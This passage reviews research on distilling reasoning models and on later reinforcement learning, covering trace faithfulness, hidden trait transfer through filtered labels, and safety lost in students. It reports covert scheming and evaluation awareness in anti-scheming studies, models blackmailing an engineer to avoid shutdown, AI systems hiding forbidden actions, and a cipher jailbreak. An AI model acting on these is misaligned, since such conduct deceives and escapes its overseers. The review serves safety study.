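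Distilled students depend heavily on their reasoning traces. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions before and after reasoning. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission problems and science. Three of DeepSeek's distilled students changed their answers 65% of the time on average, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained by RL. Many of the changes corrected a mistake. The students' confidence in their final answer often rose sharply only near the end of the trace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

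The 65% partly reflects poor first answers, since the students started out much less certain than the other models. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar final accuracy while changing their answers far less. Still, all three students are among the six models that Hu and colleagues describe as mimics. These models need their traces to reach an answer, even though trace length is a poor guide to difficulty.

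Some reasoning text nevertheless has little effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal state after each step to estimate whether its answer was already settled. Across nine models, the most common mismatch between internal state and text was a step written after the answer was settled. Replacing these steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

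Distillation had no consistent effect on empty reasoning, meaning steps written after the answer had settled. Li and colleagues compared three of DeepSeek's students with Qwen2.5 models of the same architecture. At 32 billion parameters, empty steps made up 37.4% of mismatches in the student and 57.6% in its counterpart. At seven billion, the student's share was higher, at 57.9% compared with 53.0%. Open conflicts between internal state and text made up 28.9% of mismatches in the larger student and 7.1% in its counterpart. Empty reasoning is therefore common in language models, and finding it in a student doesn't show that imitation caused it.

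### Changing the cues and the subject

An evaluator can also leave the trace alone and change details of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as by replacing the apples with bolts or mentioning the delivery before the sale without changing what happened. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models are brittle under such changes, and that this is a reason to suspect that gains in mathematics come from format.

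Misleading cues can test whether a model's trace gives the real reason for its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option, or put that option into data at the top of the prompt. They then looked at cases where the cue changed the answer but the trace didn't acknowledge it. In the two smaller students, confidence in the suggested option often grew over the course of the trace, whereas in models trained by RL it was usually high from the start. A student's trace can therefore influence its answer and still be a false account of why the student chose it.

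Testing a student on a new subject, or even a new exam in the same subject, can show whether its skill carries over along with its style. Jiang and colleagues trained a student on one medical exam and tested it on another. The student still wrote like an expert on the new exam, but its accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% before training, and the share of its steps with a factual error rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

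Polished wording could have misled the judging model, so Jiang and colleagues also rewrote the tone of the traces from the original exam and judged them again. The distilled student's error rate was still 18.6 percentage points higher. Errors also increased in traces that reached the right answer. On 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter that kept only correct answers would have passed all of those traces as labels for the next student.

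## Do clean-looking labels pass on the teacher's values?

An expert could find the false steps in those medical traces by reading them, but a student can also pick up its teacher's traits from labels in which no reader would find anything wrong. Conversely, labels can express a value clearly and the student may still not act on it in situations the labels don't cover. A model's values here are tendencies such as what it prefers, which requests it refuses and whether it deceives people.

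### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a teacher a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) saying that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted lists. The student, the same model without the prompt, trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained on lists the model had written without that prompt.

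When asked for its favourite animal, a Qwen2.5-7B student generally named its teacher's favourite more often than the control student did, but students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often. The effect was larger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

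Cloud and colleagues also tested teachers with harmful tendencies, and labels made of code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. They again found that the trait transferred, even after a filter had removed explicit and subtle references to it. A cold start normally uses filtered reasoning traces.

The two sets of number lists differed only in the teacher's prompt, so they must contain some signal, but it is hard to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart. Given one of each, it would score the right one higher about 53% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. That small edge can add up over a whole dataset. If it is real and the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed, the average scores of two sets of 10,000 lists would differ by about 7.5 standard errors. A developer could detect that difference,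 but only by comparing the lists with a clean set from the same model.

Skills can pass to a student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words. The teacher then answered general instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, almost halfway to the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters some of the time, so the labels seem to have strengthened an existing ability.

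### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a single small training step. A version for the SFT loss follows.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, θ₀, and further training moves the teacher to θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. Let p₀ be the original model's probability for a label and p_T the teacher's. Let s(y) be the gradient of log p₀(y|x), which is the direction that makes label y more probable. The student's average training step is then in the direction

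G = Σ p_T(y|x) s(y), summed over all possible labels y.

Because the teacher has moved only slightly, p_T(y|x) is approximately p₀(y|x) [1 + ε d·s(y)]. The average of s(y) under p₀ is zero, so that part drops out, and

d·G ≈ ε Σ p₀(y|x) [d·s(y)]².

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, the student's step doesn't, on average, point away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. If d increased the teacher's preference for owls, then to a first approximation, a small step on the teacher's number lists can't reduce the student's preference for them.

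Filtering doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a control student trains on labels from the original model that pass the same filter. The dot product of d with the difference between the two students' steps is approximately ε times the variance of d·s(y) over the labels that pass. This variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every label that passes has the same d·s(y).

The result holds only for small steps, and the push may be too weak to change the student's behavior. Real training takes many steps, which may explain why some students' preference for their teacher's animal decreased. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A system prompt doesn't change them, so the theorem covers the animal experiments only if the prompt acts like a small change in weights. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, d is a direction in another model's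 parameters and has no particular meaning for the student.

The theorem doesn't specify which features of the text contain the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a proposal by Zur and colleagues that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found no such numbers in the lists from a teacher with a preference for pandas. Its most frequent numbers, such as 123 and 678, were also among the control's most frequent.

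### Teachers from the same family and from others

Van der Weijden and colleagues found the effect strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, which they suggest means the vulnerability may be avoidable. Lists of single-digit numbers passed on the preference more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal.

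But a null result with one training recipe is weak evidence of immunity. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Llama-3 models also showed little effect under the standard recipe. The effect appeared when the researchers added random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, and also when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into numbers.

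The standard recipe uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but the embedding result suggests that LoRA on the usual layers isn't essential. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tuned them and no longer offers that fine-tuning, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results.

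*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect has not appeared when teacher and student come from different starting models. This is reassuring for a small project that fine-tunes a Qwen model on labels from Claude or Kimi. It does not cover DeepSeek's own cold start, because R1-Zero and R1 shared a base model. A developer also can't rely on the teacher's name to tell whether the starting models differ. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes in the style of R1, but its weights come from Qwen2.5-32B, so a student built on Qwen2.5-32B would share its starting point.

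If the teacher shares the student's starting weights, a content filter offers little protection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* discusses consensus decoding, which applies when a developer has several datasets for a task and only a minority contain a hidden trait. Consensus decoding keeps the trait out of the output, but a student trained on an affected dataset still learns it. A developer who has the unmodified teacher can train a control student on that teacher's labels and compare the two students' answers, though this only reveals traits that someone thinks to test for.

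### Safety lost to harmless labels

A student can also lose values it already had, even if its teacher is unrelated. Labels for maths, code and science contain nothing dangerous, but few of them show a refusal. Guha and colleagues gave their OpenThinker students 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, on subjects such as cybercrime and disinformation. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the table shows how many received the maximum harmfulness score. The last column shows how often each model refused 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

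| Model | Most harmful responses (out of 400) | Safe prompts refused (out of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 122 | 6 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 147 | 11 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 171 | 6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 222 | 14 |

The OpenThinker students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the first row is a fair baseline for them. DeepSeek's student started from a maths base model and had less safety training to lose. The share of most-harmful responses rose from 14.5% in the first row to 55.5% in the last.

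Guha and colleagues see a clear trade-off between reasoning and safety, and note that OpenThinker3 received no safety training of its own. Some of the increase could come from skill. The table counts only responses with the maximum score, so a student that writes fuller and more competent answers may reach it more often even if it refuses just as often.

In other tests, distilled students also refused less often, but they did not always give harmful answers more often. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared DeepSeek's six students with the models they came from. On questions a model should decline, refusal rates ranged from 25.9% to 33.0% before distillation and from 19.8% to 27.9% after. Yet the rate of harmful answers also fell in most of the models, and the highest rate dropped from 17.8% to 7.6%.

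The result for chemistry was much worse. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) reports that the student DeepSeek built from Llama 3.3 scored 7.21% on safety, 42.49 points below the original Llama, while its usefulness on legitimate questions rose slightly to 99.81%. The study attributes the drop in safety to the long traces. It found an alarming amount of detail about making illegal drugs in R1's own traces, so a student may reveal dangerous information before it reaches its answer.

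### Labels written with the rules in view

One remedy is to add labels that show the student how to handle harmful requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It adds the relevant part of its written safety rules to each prompt, and the model writes a trace that refers to them, followed by an answer. A judging model that can also see the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining labels, before a round of RL with the same judge.

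The teacher here is the same model as the student, given extra text to read. The method therefore resembles answer-visible generation, which taught a student model in medicine to invent a "ground truth". That student could only guess the diagnosis, because it differs from patient to patient. The safety rules for a category of request stay the same, however, so a student can memorise them.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the request in its trace, recognises an attempt to get round its rules, works through the relevant policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 best balanced resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) with answering harmless requests that look suspicious. The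 models differ in much more than their safety labels, so this comparison can't show how much the labels contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, also points out that people had designed those jailbreaks against models without this training. Mowshowitz expects the method to help a well-aligned model apply written rules correctly, but not to correct a model's wrong goals or fill gaps in the rules.

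OpenAI later tried the method on a broader value, with the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a general set of rules against covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Apollo Research (2025) cautions that the models are increasingly able to recognise such evaluations as tests, so some of the improvement could come from models behaving well because they recognise a test. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, explains that both models had already been through extensive alignment training. The result therefore doesn't show what the labels would do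 for a model without that training.

### Borrowed safety reasoning

Small projects often can't use the student as its own teacher. Jin, Wu and colleagues note in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that open models typically lack the advanced reasoning that deliberative alignment relies on. A stronger model then has to write the traces, which brings back the usual problems of imitation.

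Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six students (0.5 to 14 billion). Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers damaged the students' general ability more. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost 48–57% of its usefulness score after training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

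The students' failures were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The student's predictions had also moved least from the original model's on the unsafe responses. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the original model's unsafe behaviour survives fine-tuning, even when the student has learned to write safety reasoning alongside it.

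They used this to pick, from the eight responses, the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28–35% on three benchmarks, but scores also fell by 7.6% on grade-school maths and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. This suggests another reading of the evidence, that the safety labels mostly changed how the student refuses, so any helpful answer, harmful or not, may look more like one from the original model.

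Some of the unsafe behaviour comes from the labels themselves. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found five risky patterns in distilled safety traces. In one, the trace explains the components of a poison while considering a request about it. In another, the trace wavers over whether to help. A filter that checks only for a final refusal can pass such labels with the dangerous details intact. Filtering with a safety model that reads the whole response still left some traces that wavered slightly, which the paper suggests may cause part of the remaining harm.

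Even a fairly safe teacher can leave a student less safe than before. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, and jailbreaks succeeded against it only 3.1% of the time. The study suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small flaws. But a student that matched the labels perfectly would fail about as often as its teacher on similar prompts, so the extra failures must come from imperfect imitation or from damage to the student's earlier safety training. All the students also got worse at grade-school maths, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged them more generally.

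### The right action and the reasons for it

The hardest test of a value is a situation unlike any in the labels. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied such situations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), after the company's Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail the engineer to prevent this. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests after different kinds of fine-tuning.

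| Training labels | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant acts well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant acts well and weighs the ethics | 30 | about 3 |
| The same kind of labels, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The labels in the second row achieved little, even though a judging model had checked that the assistant acted well in every one. In many of them, the assistant ignored the chance to misbehave. Such a label is equally consistent with a model that rejects blackmail and one that never detected the opportunity. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues had the model write its responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and then removed the instructions. The resulting labels show the same good behaviour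 but also include reasons for it.

The advice labels look much less like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks. Their subject alone wasn't enough to make them work. In the last stage of preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice labels also did best on the overall measure in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. A released model had the same weakness. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on test-like cases therefore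 makes the test less able to reveal a problem that is still there.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. These texts have no prompt and demonstrate no response, and few of them resembled the test. Training on a large, carefully made set lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models did not fully adopt the character in the documents, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

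Another experiment from Anthropic shows that labels don't determine which value a student learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. A developer who inspected only the fine-tuning labels could not have predicted the difference.

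These methods have not ended misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have used hacking techniques against real people and systems, and have tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If teachers leave some of their reasoning unwritten when they produce labels, a judging model that reads the traces will see less of what led to each answer.

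## Does later reinforcement learning repair what imitation got wrong?

Some people think later RL corrects the bad habits a student learns from its labels, because it rewards right answers rather than resemblance to the teacher. Others think RL amplifies those habits, because it can only choose among things the student already writes.

A simple calculation shows when each view is right. Suppose a student shows some habit, such as checking its sums, in a share h of its attempts. Attempts with the habit succeed with probability a, and attempts without it succeed with probability b. The average reward is then ha + (1 − h)b, and RL pushes the log-odds of the habit by an amount proportional to

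h(1 − h)(a − b).

The factor a − b means that RL discourages a habit only if the habit lowers the success rate. The factor h(1 − h) means that RL can change a habit only if the student sometimes acts without it. This factor is 0.25 when h = 0.5 but about 0.01 when h = 0.99, so for the same a − b, RL pushes about 25 times harder on a habit the student shows half the time than on one it almost always shows. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes many habits at once through shared parameters.

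### A chemistry student, stage by stage

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, followed a student model through several stages of training. Their models, called Resonance, predict the main product of a chemical reaction, with each molecule written as a string of characters. The teacher, Kimi K3, was shown 40,000 reactions with their products, taken from a database, and wrote a short explanation of each. The student trained on each explanation followed by the recorded product, so only the explanations came from the teacher. One explanation names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts, although the product after it is right.

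The student, Qwen3-8B, then went through two stages without the teacher. In the first, rejection sampling, it made eight attempts at each training reaction and trained on the correct ones. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it on pairs of correct and wrong attempts at the same reaction, making the correct one more probable relative to the wrong one. Both stages favour attempts with correct answers, but neither is online RL, where the student keeps writing new attempts as it changes.

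| Stage of the 8B student | Accuracy (%) | Traces that backtrack (%) | Reactions solved at least once in nine attempts (%) | Points lost when told its answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 100 | – | – |
| After SFT on the teacher's traces | 31.0 | 13 | 63.8 | 3.7 |
| After rejection sampling | 38.9 | 14 | 67.4 | 4.1 |
| After DPO | 42.8 | 15 | 67.9 | 9.2 |

The cold start taught the student more than the response format. When Aneesh and colleagues put worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, 89% of its finished responses had the right format, but its accuracy stayed at 1–2%. Over half of its valid answers copied the starting material. At 1.2% accuracy, the model would produce a correct answer in eight attempts for at most about 9% of reactions, so RL would have had few correct answers to reward.

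The two later stages added 11.8 points, mostly by making the student more reliable on reactions it could already solve. The share solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4.1 points. A vote over nine attempts by the student after SFT scored 46.1%, higher than a single attempt by the final student. The gain from DPO is doubtful, because accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 34.9% under a stricter rule that counts only answers given after the student closes its reasoning block.

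Later reinforcement learning did not restore the backtracking that SFT had removed. Only 11% of the teacher's traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", perhaps because the teacher could see the product or because its instructions asked for a concise trace. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the student after SFT to consider alternatives, it used such phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. If backtracking doesn't make this student more accurate, rewarding correct answers won't bring it back.

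The student also became easier to talk out of a correct answer. Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether the answer was correct, and compared its responses with those it gave when neutrally asked to review its work. After DPO, the student abandoned 32.3% of its correct answers when told they were wrong and corrected only 6.4% of its wrong ones. The training data contained no such exchanges, so it did not reward keeping a correct answer under pressure.

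A stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 26.3% to 79.0% after SFT on the same traces, while the teacher, Kimi K3, scored 57.4%. The student leads partly because the database often omits the chemical that drives a reaction. Without that chemical in the prompt, Kimi K3 usually predicted no reaction, whereas the student had learned from the recorded products to predict one. Training on the labels also shortened the student's reasoning. Before training, only 41% of its responses finished reasoning within the length limit. Rejection sampling and DPO then raised the student's score from 79.0% to 79.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

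### Reactions with no successful attempt

In rejection sampling, the 8B student also solved far fewer of the training reactions than the formula for k attempts predicts. After SFT, 16.6% of its attempts were correct. If all the reactions had been equally hard, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.166)^8, or 77%, of them at least once in eight attempts, but it solved 51.8%. After Aneesh and colleagues discarded overlong responses, 19,668 of the 40,000 reactions (49.2%) had a usable correct answer.

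For the other half, the student had no correct attempt to learn from and could improve only through what it learned from other reactions. For example, its accuracy on reactions that form heterocycles (rings containing an atom other than carbon) was at most 1% at every stage, while the larger student reached 42.7% after training on the same traces. The larger student, by contrast, solved 65.5% of the training reactions in all eight attempts, which left few with the mix of right and wrong answers that outcome-based training needs.

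### How large should the cold start be?

Using more teacher-written labels in the cold start doesn't always produce a better final model. *SPEAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, using teacher responses to some of the problems for SFT and the remaining problems for a variant of GRPO. The final score was highest when about 30% of the data went to the cold start. *SPEAR* attributes the decline beyond that to overfitting and less varied exploration. But each increase in SFT data also left less data for RL, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cold start.

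In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions, a larger cold start improved results both before and after RL. The best size for the cold start therefore depends on the task and on what the student can already do.

RL may also fail to repair damage outside the task it trains on. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) gave a vision-language model a cold start on a specialised task. Even a tenth of a pass over the data reduced the model's general ability, and RL did not restore it. In the image-captioning experiment, a full pass lowered the score on MMMU, a broad test with images, from 51.2% to 45.2%. A reward for good captions does not directly encourage the model to recover the lost knowledge.

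### When a better SFT score leads to a worse result

Many teams start RL from the checkpoint that scores best after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using over a million GPU-hours. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the maths score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

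Overtraining was one reason a better score after SFT could be followed by a worse one after RL. Training on the same labels for eight passes instead of two improved the score after SFT but made it visibly worse after RL. Selecting the shortest labels also raised the SFT score quickly, but often led to a worse final result than using labels of varied length.

Pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, was a better guide. When Kang and colleagues used it to compare label sets, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results after RL rose from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.98 for a Mistral model. This makes sense if RL mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. Held-out loss also predicted results well for different amounts of training on the same dataset, but it can't be used to compare datasets.

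SFT scores can also mislead when choosing a loss function. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 100,000 correct responses to logic puzzles, using different losses but identical RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that gave the best score after SFT gave the worst score after RL. That loss trained the student only on tokens to which it already assigned fairly high probability. Rankings by success in many attempts did not always match the rankings after RL either, so Pass@64 may be less reliable for comparing losses than for comparing datasets.

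Zhang and colleagues propose giving less weight to a token if the student would be unlikely to continue as the teacher did. In the token-level version, the weight at position t is

G_t = γ^(T−t) Π p(y_j | x, y_<j) / q(y_j | x, y_<j), multiplied over positions j after t.

Here p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, T is the length of the label, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ = 1 and the teacher gives the rest of the label a probability of 0.72 but the student gives it 0.01, the weight is about 0.014. The reasoning is that RL will rarely take the student down that path, so learning the step that leads to it is of little use. In the most favourable puzzle experiment, weighting of this kind raised the score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%. In practice, the weights are limited to a fixed range because a product over a long label can become extremely large or small.

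### Losing and gaining variety

If a student writes nearly the same solution every time, RL has few alternatives to reinforce. Researchers often track the variety in a student's solutions with the entropy of its next-token predictions. *POPE* (2026) found that SFT before RL caused a lasting drop in entropy on hard problems, even though the labels combined a short opening from a known solution with a continuation the student could write itself. During RL, this student solved fewer hard problems than one trained with *POPE*'s own method, which uses such openings to guide the student's attempts.

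Other cold starts have increased variety. In *ASTER* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, a cold start on traces with frequent tool use gave higher entropy throughout RL than no cold start, along with better final performance. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites work by Matsutani and colleagues in which SFT increased the number of correct solution paths a model could produce. Labels can add approaches when the student can produce only one, but narrow labels can suppress existing approaches in a student that already has several.

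The training method matters too. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared SFT on preferred responses with DPO on the same responses paired with rejected ones. The DPO-trained model kept a wider range of possible continuations, which should help it explore during RL.

High entropy alone doesn't guarantee useful exploration, because a model that writes random text also has high entropy. Pass@64 is a more reliable measure because it counts only correct answers.

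### What if the reward is wrong?

RL can correct a bad label only if its reward is more reliable than the label. But the reward usually depends on an answer key, which may also contain mistakes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. If the key contains a wrong answer that the student never gives, every attempt receives zero reward and the problem contributes no training signal. If the student sometimes gives that wrong answer, RL rewards it.

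Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 maths problems with part of the answer key deliberately corrupted. The table gives its average score on six maths tests, which was 24.8% before training.

| Share of problems with a wrong key | Wrong answers the student never gives (%) | Wrong answers the student gives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
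| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

RL improved the student's score by more than ten points even when half the answer key was wrong. When 90% of the key rewarded mistakes the student was making, the student's score fell below where it started. Yang and colleagues made this second kind of error deliberately severe by choosing the wrong answers from the student's own attempts during training. A fixed key with random mistakes would match those attempts less often.

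Early in training, the student's most common answer became more accurate even on problems with a wrong key, because learning from the correct problems carried over. Yang and colleagues give a condition for this. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, γ the strength of the carry-over, and G_c and G_n the average size of the training signal from correct and wrong keys. Correct answers gain ground if

ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

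With equal signals and γ = 0.5, up to a third of the key can be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the student initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the key's wrong answer. A cold start that taught a consistent false rule could break this assumption, and RL with the same false rule in its key would then strengthen the error.

Their remedy replaces an answer in the key with the student's most common answer, provided this answer has usually been the most common so far and is becoming more frequent. When half the answers in the key were wrong, the average score rose from 36.1% to 44.9% for the first kind of error and from 35.5% to 41.9% for the second. Like any majority vote, this can still preserve a mistake the student makes consistently.

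When no answer key exists, learning only from failures may be safer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, trained a model to find buttons and other items on a screen, using its most confident guess in place of a correct answer. Answers far from this guess are almost certainly wrong, but answers near it may be wrong too. Penalising the distant answers without rewarding the near ones worked slightly better on two difficult benchmarks than doing both. The method depends on wrong answers being easy to identify, which is less often true of written reasoning.

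### The teacher marks the student's own text

On-policy distillation addresses compounding error by training the student on text it has written itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. The reward for a token is

r_t = log q(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

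where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. In the apple problem, suppose the student writes "23 − 8 = 16" after giving "16" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives it 0.001. The reward for that token is about −5.3. If the student then writes "16 + 6 = 22", the teacher may give "22" a high probability, because it follows from the line before. The penalty therefore falls on the mistake rather than on its consequences, whereas ordinary RL gives one reward for the whole response.

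The average of this reward over the student's responses is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖q), where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. SFT minimises KL(q‖p) instead. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one of them. Reverse KL is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the KL that SFT minimises is infinite. A small student can therefore do fairly well under reverse KL by mastering one of its teacher's methods.

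On-policy distillation can take much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines cites results for a Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 competition problems after SFT on teacher responses. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In its own replication, Thinking Machines raised an eight-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that reaching 70% through more SFT would take 9 times as much computation if the labels already existed and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both estimates rely on extrapolating the SFT results and leave out the computation used to train the teacher.

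As with soft labels, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out many commercial teachers. The standard method also requires both models to use the same tokens.

### On-policy distillation may need its own cold start

The teacher's scores may be of little use in on-policy distillation if the teacher and student reason too differently. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 responses from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. This student did better throughout distillation than one that started without the fine-tuning, and its most probable tokens overlapped more with the teacher's. It had also received far more training, so the comparison doesn't show that the cold start was the best use of the extra computation.

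A higher-scoring teacher did not always help. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model as the student. When the teacher was a version of the same model trained further with RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. The student did not improve when the teacher was DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter distilled model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained one.

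On-policy distillation can undo RL. When Li and colleagues used a model's pre-RL version to teach the RL-trained version, the student lost almost all its gains from RL. The seven-billion-parameter teacher caused nearly the same loss, although it scored slightly higher than the student on benchmarks. The student was learning to reason like its teacher, even when this made it worse.

The teacher's help also weakens on long responses. Li and colleagues cut the student's responses at different points and had each model continue from there. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens its lead was 2 points. Training worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. Letting the student write its own text therefore means that the teacher, rather than the student, has to work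 from unfamiliar text.

### How much comes from the teacher?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, counted a teacher's mark on a final answer as wrong if it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged an incorrect one. By this measure, 30.6% of the marks were wrong for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. The larger teacher discouraged almost every answer, whether correct or not. Yet a student trained only on responses with wrong marks improved about as much as one trained on all responses.

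These rates probably overstate the noise. As in the apple problem, a wrong answer can follow from an earlier mistake that the teacher may already have penalised. Ding and Zhang examined only the tokens of the final answer, so they would not have counted that penalty.

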